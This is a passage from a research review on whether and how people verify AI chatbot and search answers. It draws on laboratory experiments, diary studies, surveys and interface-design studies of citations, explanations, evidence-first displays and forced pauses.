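This experiment is better evidence than Yazan and colleagues' that whether people check depends on the question as well as the person. People felt surer of the answer beforehand when they used the chatbot alone than when they used both the chatbot and search, with average confidence of 3.5 out of 7 compared with 2.2. They turned to search after the chatbot mainly to check its answer, whereas they turned to the chatbot after search because the results had disappointed them. Their checking therefore depended on how sure they felt, but Mayerhofer and colleagues found no similar link between the choice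 of tool and whether people's initial answers were right.

Participants in this study also differed from one another. Two used some checking tactic in every task, and five never used one. People may have different general levels of trust and adjust them when a question seems hard. Yazan and colleagues used six similar questions, which would reveal the differences between people but hide the adjustments for difficulty.

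*Learning by Chatting?* followed people for longer, in their own homes. The researchers assigned 80 people to spend eight days learning about nutrition and meal planning with either ChatGPT or Google, and to keep a diary of how they did it. The Google group switched off AI Overviews. Only 14 people in the ChatGPT group and 21 in the Google group finished.

The ChatGPT users described consulting another source to check something in 3 of their 98 diary entries, and two of those came from the same person. The Google users did so in 27 of 140. Google users also mentioned choosing sources for their credibility in 43 entries, and ChatGPT users in none. In three other entries, all from the ChatGPT group, users said they intended to check something but didn't describe doing so. One of them suspected that the chatbot's information dated from 2023, and another didn't trust a chatbot with health questions.

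The expected-loss rule predicts that people will doubt information without checking it when the chance of error has risen but checking still takes too much effort. The participants may instead have checked and left it out of their diaries. Because so few people finished the study and each wrote several entries, the difference between 3% and 19% is only a rough guide. But it is in the same direction as the result of the shopping experiment, and these participants had more reason to care whether the information was right because they were studying a subject over several days.

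### How the setting changes behavior

People in Yazan and colleagues' experiment opened a page of some kind for about 62% of the questions. In the field experiment with AI Overviews, people clicked a link in only 28% of the searches that showed an Overview, and many of those clicks were for purposes other than checking the answer. Several features of the laboratory probably explain the difference.

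Yazan and colleagues added a search button to encourage checking. It sat directly under the chatbot's answer and filled in the query for the user, so a check took less effort than usual. After each question, the researchers also asked people which option the chatbot had chosen, to make sure they had read its answer. This may have reminded people that the chatbot could be wrong. In the shopping experiment, by contrast, people had a task to finish and could leave ChatGPT, but few did.

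Paid participants are also answering someone else's questions, so they have no use for the answers once the session ends. That should make them check less, but they may expect the researchers to judge their work, which should make them check more. Most people who started Yazan and colleagues' survey quit after the introduction because they would have had to install the tracking extension. Those who stayed may trust technology more than most people do, or they may be more diligent.

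The researchers made half of the chatbot's answers wrong, far more than the 9% in Oumi's test of AI Overviews, so anyone who checked a few would have had a good chance of noticing that this chatbot was unreliable. Yet participants did not check more as the session went on. The researchers also picked wrong answers that were plausible and common on the web, so participants could not show whether they would spot the odd-looking errors that real systems also make. The experiment may therefore underestimate people's ability to choose which answers to check.

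These experiments don't test the second prediction, that people check more when an error would have worse consequences for them, because none of them varied the consequences of being wrong. The stakes were also low. Ten pence is too little to show how people would treat an answer about a drug dose, and nobody in the health experiment was deciding on their own treatment.

### Checks that didn't help

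Despite all their searching, people in Yazan and colleagues' experiment did badly when the chatbot was wrong. Based on the statistical model, their estimated chance of choosing the right answer to a question of average difficulty was about 70% when the chatbot was right and 23% when it was wrong. Guessing at random among the four options would be right 25% of the time.

Opening more ordinary pages did not predict accuracy, partly because the researchers built the questions around conflicting sources and took the chatbot's wrong answer from the most common misleading answer in the search results. Opening them would probably have helped more on questions where most web sources agree.

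People who generally used more AI sources were more accurate, and Yazan and colleagues suggest that people could use a second AI system as a check. The evidence for this advice is thin, because the same person was no more accurate on the questions where they used more AI sources. Both results would also appear if better-informed people liked to consult several systems. The link was clear only on questions that the chatbot had got right, where a second system may have stopped people from rejecting a correct answer.

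How well people knew terms such as "hallucination" and "large language model" was a better predictor on those questions. People who knew more of these terms didn't check more often, but they more often reached the right answer when the chatbot was wrong. They may have been better at judging what they found.

The chatbot's tone mattered a little. Half the participants got a warm version, which opened with "Amazing question!", added emojis and offered to explore the topic further. The odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm version (p = 0.03), although people checked no less. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases overreliance by nudging people to side with the chatbot when sources conflict. But the warm version raised agreement with right answers by nearly as much (p = 0.06), so it seems to have made people more likely to agree with the chatbot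 whether it was right or wrong. It had no clear effect on accuracy.

Mayerhofer and colleagues also found almost no correlation between checking and being right (0.03 across the 88 tasks). Harder questions may have prompted both more checking and more mistakes, which would hide some of the benefit of checking. The most common tactic, judging a page by its website, was also a weak one. The results for the four questions suggest another reason for the low correlation. The right answers come from reviews by Cochrane, an organization that pools the evidence from clinical trials. Confidence is on a scale of 1 to 7.

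| Question | Right answer | Correct before | Correct after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do antioxidants help female subfertility? | No | 64% | 36% | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| Do sealants prevent decay in permanent teeth? | Yes | 77% | 100% | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Does melatonin help with jet lag? | Yes | 55% | 95% | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| Does traction help low back pain? | No | 59% | 14% | 2.1 | 5.5 |

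People moved toward "yes" on every question. The share who thought traction worked rose from 41% before searching to 86% afterwards. Someone who looks up a treatment finds pages by people who offer it or write about it, and most of those pages are favorable. Searching therefore makes people more accurate when the treatment works and less accurate when it doesn't, but more confident either way. The chatbot can't be the only cause, since people had used the search engine in 21 of the 22 attempts at the traction question.

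*ChatGPT vs. Google* (2023) likewise found that access to both tools did not solve the problem. Participants using ChatGPT struggled with fact-checking tasks that required them to resolve conflicting information, and when participants had both tools, their results fell between those for each tool alone.

### Searches that mislead

Researchers had seen the same thing with false news before chatbots were common. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) describes five experiments in which Americans judged whether popular news articles were true. In the first, the researchers encouraged a random half of the 3,006 participants to search online before deciding. This encouragement made people 19% more likely to believe an article that professional fact-checkers rated false or misleading, an increase of 5.7 percentage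 points.

In the second experiment, people judged an article, searched, and judged it again. Of those who had rightly called a false article false, 17.6% changed their verdict to true, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it changed to false. The effect was about the same when other people judged the same articles three to six months after publication, when fact-checkers had had time to catch up. It also held for articles about COVID-19, which reliable outlets were covering heavily.

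The fifth experiment recorded what Google showed people. When they pasted in a false article's headline or address, 77% of their searches returned at least one unreliable news site in the top ten results, compared with 21% of their other searches. One article warned of an "engineered famine". Searches that included "famine" but not "engineered famine" returned no unreliable sites, while 63% of searches with the full phrase returned at least one. Aslett and colleagues call this a data void, because the sources that use the phrase are almost all unreliable.

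People who saw only very reliable search results were no more likely to believe a false article than people who hadn't searched. That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since the results people saw depended partly on the search terms they chose.

Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles, by 15 percentage points in the fifth experiment, compared with 10.7 for false ones. As with the health questions, it pushed them toward believing whatever they were looking up, which helped only when it was true.

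The effect isn't universal. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* (2023), 104 people watched misleading videos and found them less credible after searching the internet. They were already doubtful before they searched, which may have led them to look for contradictions instead of confirmation.

These experiments concern news and videos, and Aslett and colleagues collected their data before Google introduced AI Overviews, so the size of the effect may not carry over to AI answers, but the mechanism could. Chatbots that search the web often take their errors from it, and a person who searches for an answer in the chatbot's words is likely to find the page that the error came from. For example, someone who types "Bob Marley museum 1987" would probably find pages that give 1987. Searching with only the original question is safer, but the button in Yazan and colleagues' experiment did this and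 the results still included misleading pages.

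## What people say about checking: surveys, interviews and observed work

In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) studied why people check some AI answers and not others. The researchers, who work for Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, surveyed 1,503 people in May 2025. The sample matched the US population in age, gender, race, region and income. In one open-ended question, they asked whether people check the results of generative AI and, if so, why and how. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always did. Another 24% said they checked rarely or never.

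### Reasons for checking and for not bothering

Most of the reasons people gave correspond to a term in the expected-loss rule, d·p·L > c. Some people checked because a mistake would have consequences for them (L). They didn't want to send a client something wrong or look stupid in front of colleagues, or their company required them to check. Others had already caught AI systems making errors or inventing references, so they expected more errors (p). People who didn't check said that they used AI only for entertainment, that it was usually right, or that checking was an extra step (c).

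Neither the search logs nor the laboratory experiments tested the second prediction, that people check more when an error would harm them more. These answers support it, but people may act out of habit and come up with sensible reasons afterwards.

One person checked answers at first, but came to trust the AI more after long use and stopped. Stopping may be reasonable if they had checked dozens of answers and found no errors, but not if they had checked only a few.

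About 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted something they knew. Kelley and colleagues point out that this fails when all the errors are hard to spot.

Another person complained that "having to check the results seems to defeat the purpose of AI", and asked for quick ways to do it. Whether the complaint is right depends on how long the task would take without AI. Suppose that finding a fact with a search engine takes 6 minutes and asking an AI system takes 1. If a check takes 3 minutes, someone who checks every answer still saves 2 minutes each time. If a check takes 5 minutes, they save nothing. This is probably the case for the opening year of Bob Marley's museum, because confirming it means finding a reliable source, which is the same work as looking it up without AI. The complaint is a good argument against checking everything, but not against checking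 the few answers that matter. Even at 5 minutes a check, someone who checks one answer in four spends an average of 2.25 minutes per answer instead of 6.

Survey respondents also saw sample notices and could highlight words they liked or disliked. Likes outnumbered dislikes by 4 to 1 for "Verify the results", but by only 1.5 to 1 for "AI can make mistakes". Most people already believed the warning, since 70% had said that AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Some wanted to know how to check, and which kinds of answer were least reliable. Kelley and colleagues advise companies to give specific instructions instead of vague, repeated warnings. They measured only whether people liked the wording, so the survey doesn't show whether either sentence makes anyone check.

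A second American survey produced very different percentages. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) at the University of Copenhagen and Meta asked 1,000 AI users about verifying answers. Only 14 (1.4%) said they always did, compared with 13% in the other survey. Another 39 said they never did, and the remaining 94.7% said they sometimes did. Differences in the questions could explain much of the gap, since someone typing a quick reply may well write "always" when they mean "usually".

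Both surveys suggest that most people check some answers and not others. In Warren and colleagues' survey, 38.9% said high stakes prompted them to check. The researchers also interviewed eight people, one of whom said that knowing a chatbot's confidence would help them decide "how much research I should put in myself".

### Sixteen researchers at work

Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 11 doctoral students and 5 postdoctoral researchers check AI answers during their own work. The participants came from fields such as law, finance and psychology. Each spent half an hour thinking aloud while doing a task they had already planned to do with an AI tool, such as finding papers or summarizing one, and then took part in an interview. They learned only at the end that the study was about verification.

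Participants often started checking when something in the answer clashed with what they knew. One person thought a summary didn't sound like the paper's authors. Another noticed that the chatbot had merged two items from a list. Participants were also suspicious of bold claims without a reference, and of long answers that cited no more than five sources in the text but listed many more, 33 in one case.

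Noticing such a clash usually takes some knowledge of the subject. Participants summarizing a paper they knew checked selected points, while those with an unfamiliar paper often accepted the summary. In terms of the expected-loss rule, knowledge helps people see that an answer is probably wrong and makes checking quicker. But a summary of an unfamiliar paper is no less likely to be wrong, and its reader is less able to notice errors. These researchers therefore did much of their checking where they already had some protection against errors. Four of them, however, insisted that verification was essential whatever the topic.

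Six participants put off checking until they were ready to use the information in a thesis, paper or dataset. This can save time. Suppose a chatbot makes 20 claims that each take 5 minutes to check, and only 4 end up in the thesis. Checking only those 4 takes 20 minutes instead of 100. But by then, a false claim may already have influenced which papers the person read and which ideas they pursued. Visani Scozzi and colleagues also warn that the later check may never happen.

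One successful check could lead someone to stop checking, although it reveals little about the other answers. A participant who had received inaccurate quotations before looked up a new one, found both halves of it in the paper, and accepted the next two without checking them.

The participants' methods had mixed success:

| Method | Where it helped | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the chatbot again | Told one person whether a paper used a certain term | Gave another person invented references and the same two links, over three attempts |
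| Looking up a reference elsewhere | Showed that a reference was missing from Google Scholar | Can't show whether a real work supports the claim |
| Searching a source for the chatbot's words | Found "mind perception" after "mind perception theory" gave no match | Failed when the chatbot had reworded the passage |
| Using a second AI tool | Gave a fuller summary of a paper | Meant downloading the paper and uploading it again |

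Visani Scozzi and colleagues count the missing reference as a failure of the method. The search failed to provide a real source, but it worked as a check because it exposed a fake one.

### Sources that waste the reader's time

Invented references and dead links made checks longer, but sources that only looked relevant were harder to spot. The chatbots tended to restate the question and then list sources whose titles or descriptions seemed to fit it. Participants sometimes had to read a paper to find out that it wasn't relevant. Visani Scozzi and colleagues call this an illusion of relevance.

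One participant was looking for papers on storytelling in the design of health projects. When the chatbot's second answer listed papers on other subjects, the participant went back to the original prompt, saw that it said "narratives", and wondered whether that was the problem. But the first answer had mentioned storytelling in its opening paragraph. The participant realized only after rereading the conversation that the chatbot had never suggested suitable papers.

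In foraging terms, these sources had a strong scent that didn't match their contents. A search engine shows each page's title and usually some of its text, whereas a chatbot can describe a source in words taken from the reader's question. If half the sources are irrelevant and each takes 4 minutes to open and judge, finding a relevant one takes 8 minutes on average, twice as long as it would with accurate descriptions. The reader can't avoid this by choosing links more carefully, because the descriptions themselves are misleading.

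An inaccurate description can also make someone reject a useful source. The research tool Consensus wrongly labeled one paper a systematic review (a structured survey of earlier studies), and a participant who didn't want reviews discarded it without discovering the mistake.

### When checking takes more effort

In *Alignment Debt*, Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025) surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria. They use "alignment debt" to mean the extra work people do when an AI system poorly fits their language, culture, internet connection or other needs. Most respondents were young and well educated, and used AI daily. About 85% said they checked AI answers against other sources, most often with Google.

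Of the people who complained of wrong, misleading or unsourced answers, 91.5% said they checked, compared with 80.8% of the others. This fits the third prediction, that people check more when they expect more errors. Checking could also lead to the complaints, since people who check more will find more to complain about.

Half the sample named at most one source for checking. People with one kind of problem named 1.48 sources on average, and people with all four kinds named 3.50, but only six people had all four. The figures also seem to count kinds of source, such as Google or Wikipedia, rather than pages, so someone who read five pages found through Google would count as using one source.

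People with slow or weak connections were slightly less likely to check (80.7%, compared with 87.2%). This fits the first prediction, because each page takes them longer to open and sometimes costs them more, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Checking took much more effort for the blind users in *Finding the Signal in the Noise*, who gave up on AI tools when errors made it too much work. If an AI tool mentions a button that doesn't exist, a sighted person can see that it isn't there, but a blind person has to go through the menus with a screen reader to find out. To test an instruction, they carry it out, wait for the screen reader to describe the result, and sometimes undo it. Testing can also do damage. One participant refused to try a suggested reset because it could have erased settings that would take a long time to restore.

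Earlier research cited in the study found that blind users spent an average of 106 seconds getting through search results, compared with about 36 seconds for sighted users. If every check takes three times as long, an error has to be three times as harmful, or three times as likely, to justify checking. Accepting the answer unchecked doesn't avoid the problem, because faulty software instructions fail when the person follows them. The participants' decision to quit AI tools fits Kuhle's model, in which people ignore more sources as checking gets harder. But all 14 still used AI daily, so they had presumably given up on it only for particular problems.

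They also wanted forums to mark the answers that had worked for other people. One person's check could then save everyone else the trouble.

### Foraging theory in a two-country survey

*Information Foraging With Generative AI* (Klein-Avraham, Jonas and colleagues, 2026) uses foraging theory to analyze survey data from August and September 2024 on 562 people in Germany and 500 in Israel. It measures the benefits of AI by how comprehensible and responsive people found it, and the costs by how much people knew about its limitations, based on three true-or-false questions. It defines a person's diet as the range of purposes they used AI for and the most complex kind of information they sought from it, with science ranked as the most complex.

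The researchers then sorted the 413 regular users into groups with similar answers. In Germany, the group that rated AI most highly also knew the least about its limitations, and all 24 of its members used AI for scientific information. In the largest German group, which knew the most about AI's limitations, 63% used it for this purpose. Klein-Avraham and colleagues see a similar pattern in Israel, but the share there ranged only from 62% to 76% across the three groups, and the differences could be due to chance. The finding therefore depends heavily on one group of 24 people in Germany.

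Treating knowledge of AI's limitations as a cost is also odd, because a person who doesn't know that chatbots invent things loses as much from an invented answer as anyone else, but doesn't expect the loss. The survey measured what people use AI for, not whether they check its answers, so all 24 may have checked everything, though people who don't expect errors have little reason to.

### Why people report more checking than logs record

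*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) observed how people used the references in chatbot answers. Click and hover rates stayed below 25% on every platform, and for ChatGPT they were about 12% and 22%. Satisfaction remained high, even with systems whose references were less accurate. On Google, people clicked a source cited in an AI Overview in about 1% of visits. Compared with these figures, people in the surveys seem to exaggerate how often they check.

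But surveys count people, while logs usually count answers or page visits. If everyone asked 20 questions a day and checked two of the answers, 100% of people could truthfully say in a survey that they check sometimes, while logs would show checks on only 10% of answers. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, which provides both counts, 87% of participants checked at least one answer in some way, but they opened an ordinary web page for only 55% of the questions. The 75% in the American survey could therefore be accurate.

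In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 chatbot users, mostly students in computing and engineering. About 67% agreed with the statement "Before I act on chatbot information, I double-check it". If they meant that they look at another source every time, their habits are very different from those in most of the logs.

One likely reason is that people like to appear careful, a bias that Oyemike and colleagues acknowledge may have affected their results. The order of questions may add to this. Kelley and colleagues asked people how often AI makes mistakes, then about five kinds of mistake, and only then whether they checked, so answering "no" would have sounded careless.

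Memory probably distorts the answers too. Catching an invented reference is memorable, but deciding not to check takes a second and is easy to forget. People who hardly notice skipping a check can't accurately report how often they do it. Visani Scozzi and colleagues missed most of the quick decisions not to verify, even though their participants were thinking aloud.

People also use the word "check" loosely. Some respondents to the American survey meant reviewing the grammar or tone, or making sure the answer was relevant. Only 25% of respondents mentioned comparing the answer with other sources, about a third as many as said they checked. When Pyae asked which kinds of output people always verify, 68% chose facts, 52% chose numbers and 37% chose creative ideas. An idea for a story can't be true or false, so people who chose creative ideas must have meant something else by "verify", perhaps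 judging whether the idea was any good.

Logs, by contrast, miss some checks. The academics often compared an answer with what they already knew, which can expose an error without a click. People therefore probably check more than the logs show and less than they say.

The two methods also give different results on trust. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open an ordinary page. Pyae found no correlation between trust and stated checking (r = 0.01), and concludes that checking can be a routine that has little to do with distrust. But the survey measured trust and checking with one question each, and nearly half the sample chose the middle option for trust. Five people gave the same answer to all ten rating questions, which suggests they weren't paying attention. Without them, the correlation was −0.12, and the data were compatible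 with anything from −0.28 to 0.04. People in the larger American survey often gave trust as a reason for not checking and distrust as a reason for checking. Trust probably reduces checking, although perhaps by less than the experiment suggests.

A better study would record people's chatbot use for a week, pick a few answers at random each evening, and ask what, if anything, they had done to check each one. This would rely less on memory and let researchers compare what each person said with what they did.

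### What the logs can't explain

Six of the 16 academics accepted inaccuracies they had noticed. One saw that a chatbot had written "GPT-4" where the paper said "GPT-4V", a different version of the model, but decided that it made no difference and moved on. In a log, this would look like overreliance, because the participant accepted a wrong answer without opening the source.

The same participant did want to check where the paper's data came from, because the point of the task was to understand the dataset. Within half an hour, the participant had ignored an error that didn't matter and looked into a point that did. This selective checking is closer to the diet model than the all-or-nothing behavior in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, where all six questions had the same small stakes. People may have a general habit of checking or not checking but depart from it when an answer matters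 to them. This evidence comes from a small group with professional training in judging sources, which most people who ask a chatbot about a medicine or a tax rule don't have.

The interviews also explain why participants skipped some checks, which a log would record only as unopened sources. One participant, who was looking for research ideas, didn't check where the chatbot's suggestions came from because "It's the idea that counts". Another recognized the term "intersectionality" and the scholar behind it, accepted the suggestion, and planned to consult digital libraries later.

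## Making checks cheaper or harder to skip: experiments with interface design

If people skip checks because checking takes too much effort, making checks easier should help them catch more errors. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this with mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, and an AI system suggested one. The researchers simulated the AI to set its accuracy at 80%, close to the 83.5% that people had achieved alone in pilot tests.

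Some participants saw only the AI's suggested exit, while others also saw its route highlighted on the maze as an explanation. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so people could find the mistake by following the route instead of solving the maze.

### Effort and reward in a maze

In the first experiment, 340 people worked on mazes of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. Without a highlighted route, people accepted more wrong suggestions on the medium mazes than on the small ones. With the route highlighted, they accepted fewer wrong suggestions on the large mazes, but there was no clear difference on the small or medium ones.

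Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected no effect on the small mazes, because following the route takes about as much effort as solving the maze. They think this is why many earlier experiments found that explanations didn't reduce overreliance. If someone has to answer a question about a short text, for example, reading the AI's reasoning may take as long as answering the question. They had expected an improvement on the medium mazes but didn't find one.

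In the second experiment, some people got the route in words ("left, left, up, right") instead of as a line. On medium and large mazes, they accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the line, and about as many as people who got no explanation. The words and the line contain the same information, so the difference almost certainly comes from how much effort each takes to use. This is the best evidence so far for the first prediction, that people check more when checking takes less effort.

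The third experiment made errors even more obvious by turning the route blue after it went through a wall. The 15 people who saw this version had about 45 chances to accept a wrong suggestion and never did. But the blue line appeared only when the AI was wrong, so it worked as an error alarm. A company that could build such an alarm for ordinary questions could use it to correct the answers.

The fourth experiment tested the second prediction, that people check more when an error would cost them more. The 114 participants earned a bonus of 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was 50 cents. The highlighted route had more than twice the effect of the bonus (2.47 compared with 0.93 in the researchers' statistical models).

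Money can't be the whole explanation. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the mazes in this experiment, so checking for a 50-cent bonus was worth at most 12.5 cents on average, or about 38 seconds' pay at the $12 an hour that most of these experiments paid. For a 1-cent bonus, it was worth less than a second's pay. Yet the highlighted route had reduced overreliance in the first experiment, which paid no bonus. Many of these participants seem to have wanted to get the answers right, like the people who checked every answer in Yazan and colleagues' study.

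In a fifth experiment, the researchers measured how much money an explanation was worth to 76 people. People valued explanations more when they were easier to follow and when the mazes were harder.

These experiments recorded which suggestions people accepted but not whether they traced the route, so the drop in errors is only indirect evidence that people checked more. On the largest mazes, people also chose the right exit more often, although the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. Participants had an advantage over most chatbot users because they knew from experience that the AI made mistakes. They had practiced with it and learned after each practice maze whether their answer was right.

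### Explanations that let people verify an answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps a person verify the AI's answer. The paper compares this to problems in computer science that are hard to solve but easy to check. Working out how to color a complicated map with three colors so that no neighbors match can take a very long time, but checking a finished map only requires looking at each border.

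A highlighted route through a maze lets a person check the AI's answer, but many AI explanations don't. For example, a system that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend may list the factors that most influenced its prediction. The list describes how the system reached its prediction, but a judge can't use it to find out whether the prediction is right.

Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments, including the maze study, and judge each by whether a person and an AI working together did better than either would alone. By their classification, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer in five cases, and the pair did better in all five. In 21 of the other 24, the pair did not do better. In the remaining three it did, but it also did when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence score.

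The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known. Some of their classifications are also debatable. In two of the studies, people answered multiple-choice questions about long texts with the help of written explanations. Fok and Weld classified the explanations in one study as allowing verification and those in the other as not, perhaps because the first were interactive. A better test would have people who don't know the results rate how easy each explanation makes it to verify the answer.

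In the later *HoT* experiment, students worked faster with highlights but still accepted many wrong answers, which suggests that saving effort isn't enough. In the maze, a wrong route visibly went through a wall. But the *HoT* highlights showed the facts behind an answer, and an AI system can pick out the right facts and still reason badly from them.

A maze also contains everything a person needs to check the answer, but a question about the world usually doesn't. For factual questions, Fok and Weld recommend showing an extract from a trusted source. That would work well for the question about the Bob Marley museum if the extract came from the Daily Gleaner's report of the opening. An extract from a page that gives the wrong year would make the check just as quick but leave the reader more confident in the wrong answer.

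### Why citations cut both ways

A citation saves the person from looking for a source, which makes the answer easier to check. It also makes the answer look better supported, so the person may see less need to check it. Either effect could be larger, depending on the case.

Suppose someone whose time is worth $20 an hour needs three minutes to check an answer without a link, and checks catch 80% of errors. If the person thinks the answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, then under the expected-loss rule the check is worthwhile when an error would cost more than $12.50. If a link cuts the check to two minutes but also lowers the person's estimate of the chance of error to 5%, the check is worthwhile only when an error would cost more than about $16.70, so the person checks fewer answers. This happens whenever the link lowers the estimated chance of error by a larger proportion than it shortens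 the check.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, measured how references affect trust in AI answers. In spring 2024, they showed 4,927 Americans Google's AI answers to nine questions, such as whether gun control affects crime and how often adults need vaccines. One group saw the answers with clickable references and another saw the same text without them. People rated their trust in each answer on a seven-point scale. References raised trust by 0.09 points, a statistically significant but very small effect.

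When the researchers showed people references, they sometimes included broken, irrelevant or invented ones. This made no detectable difference to trust. But in seven of the nine tasks they replaced only one reference, so a person could open another and find nothing wrong. In the other two, Google's original references were already faulty, so everyone who was shown references saw bad ones.

The better evidence comes from one of those two tasks, about government policy on inflation, where references raised trust even though the originals were faulty. But references clearly raised trust in only three of the nine tasks, so people don't respond to them in the same way on every subject.

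Li and Aral also report that people whose answers included references clicked more and spent longer on each task, but this is weak evidence that they checked the answers. Li and Aral recorded clicks even in the group without references, so some of the clicks must have been on other things. The extra time could have gone into checking or into reading the names of the sources. People who trusted the AI more clicked more but spent less time, which would be odd if most clicks were checks.

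Some participants saw a general explanation of how Google's AI search works, including its strengths and weaknesses. On average, the explanation had no effect on their trust. This fits Fok and Weld's argument, because people can't use a description of the system to check a particular answer.

Others saw a line with a percentage, made up at random by the researchers, of users who had found the AI's information on the topic helpful. Participants shown high percentages trusted the information about 0.2 points more than those shown low ones, a larger difference than the references made. Reports of other people's experience could save a lot of checking, as the blind users who wanted forums to mark working answers hoped. But they can also mislead, because readers can't easily tell whether anyone checked.

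In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their own. The chatbot gave short answers with zero, one or five citations. Some citations led to relevant pages. Others were random, taken from earlier participants' questions, and usually had nothing to do with the answer. Citations raised trust, but five raised it no more than one did. People trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, so at least some of them noticed the difference.

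A person could check a citation by moving the mouse over its number to see the page's address. The address can show that a link is irrelevant, but not whether the page supports the answer. Although this check takes only about a second, people checked just 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%.

The people who checked were selective. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 checked at least one answer, and those 83 checked an average of 2.3 answers out of ten. But in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, most people opened an ordinary page for every question or for none. People may choose more carefully when they ask their own questions and the subjects vary. Some of the hovering may have been accidental.

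People had less trust in the answers they checked than in the ones they didn't. They may have checked because they were already suspicious, or become suspicious because of what they found. Ding and colleagues prefer the first explanation, but they asked about trust only after people had the chance to check.

Missing or badly placed links don't fully explain the low rate of checking. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, found that all nine AI systems they examined put references in the text, and seven showed a preview when the user hovered over one. Yet the 12 students in their user study seldom hovered over or clicked the references, even though their task was to evaluate the accuracy of the answers.

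The students used ChatGPT's references most. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer, compared with 2.1 for DeepSeek, but the systems differed in too many other ways to attribute the result to the number of references. Small differences between systems also mean little with only 12 students.

None of these three studies shows whether citations help people reach the right answer. Li and Aral mostly asked about policy debates, and Ding and colleagues didn't check whether the chatbot's answers were correct. Ouyang and Narechania report clicks and satisfaction, but not how well the students judged accuracy. But the studies suggest that adding links changes what people think of an answer more reliably than it makes them check it.

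### Evidence first, forced pauses and quoted passages

Another approach is to make people look at the evidence before they see the answer. Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) tried this in *VArify* with a chatbot for food scientists. The chatbot draws on a database of links among foods, chemicals and diseases, which software extracted from more than 155,000 scientific papers.

The researchers first watched five graduate students use an ordinary version, with the answer on the left and tables of evidence on the right. The researchers had planted errors, for example by reversing the meaning of positive and negative links between chemicals and diseases. The students tended to read the answer first, then look in the tables for rows that agreed with it. One stopped after finding "a couple of strings of information" that matched. Another didn't check answers they had expected.

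VArify first shows a short summary of the evidence and a diagram of the links, and reveals the answer only after the user ticks a box to confirm having reviewed them. The user can also correct the search behind the answer and run it again.

Six food scientists tried the system on questions such as which foods are relevant to heart disease. One searched the diagram for answers before ticking the box, as the designers had intended. Another got very few results and found that the system had looked up "pulmonary heart disease", a narrower condition. After the scientist corrected the term, the system found more evidence.

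The design also had problems. One participant found the delay confusing because the summary seemed unrelated to the question, and two sometimes overlooked the box. A language model writes the summary, so it may leave out or distort something important, and a person who relies on it is just trusting one AI text instead of another. VArify also can't help with a fact that the search has missed and the user doesn't know.

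Lee and colleagues had no comparison group and didn't measure time or accuracy. Their study shows that some experts will use evidence they see first, but not that this makes them check more or make fewer mistakes. The participants were also specialists with at least three years' experience, in hour-long sessions about their own field. Someone looking up a museum's opening hours is unlikely to put up with the same procedure.

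VArify's quoted passages look more promising for ordinary use. For many links in the database, users can open the supporting sentence from the paper. One scientist doubted that blueberries contain curcumin, the yellow substance in turmeric. According to the quoted passage, researchers had injected curcumin into the blueberries as an experiment, so the software had wrongly recorded a treatment as an ingredient. Without the quotation, the scientist would have had to find the paper and search it for the passage.

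A quotation beside each claim could shorten many checks, since the reader would only have to compare the two. But a quotation also hides the rest of the page. The Wikipedia article on the Bob Marley museum contains both 1986 and 1987. If a chatbot quoted only the sentence with 1987, the reader wouldn't see the disagreement, which is the only visible sign of a problem. Showing the surrounding text, or quoting any passage on the page that disagrees, would take longer to read but make the check fairer.

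A simpler approach is to force people to pause. In a 2021 study, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested "cognitive forcing functions", which make people think before accepting an AI suggestion, for example by making them wait for the explanation. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, these reduced overreliance but also made people reject more of the AI's correct suggestions. People did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so companies that use those designs risk losing customers.

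In foraging terms, a pause removes the reward for skipping a check. If a person has to wait 20 seconds anyway, the first 20 seconds of checking take no extra time. This works only if the person keeps their attention on the answer, and someone at a computer can easily read an email instead.

The effect of a pause on accuracy depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose a pause leads people to correct an extra 20% of the wrong answers. If half the answers are wrong, as in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, that corrects 10 more answers in every 100. If only 9% are wrong, it corrects fewer than two more, and wrongly rejecting just 2% of the right answers would cancel the gain. A forced pause can therefore improve accuracy in a laboratory but do more harm than good with an accurate system, where nearly every pause delays a right answer.

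### When to interrupt an agent

The later someone catches an AI agent's error, the more work the error can spoil. If an agent puts the wrong item in a shopping cart at step 2 and nobody notices until step 12, the agent may have to redo almost everything. But a person who has to approve every step gains little from using an agent.

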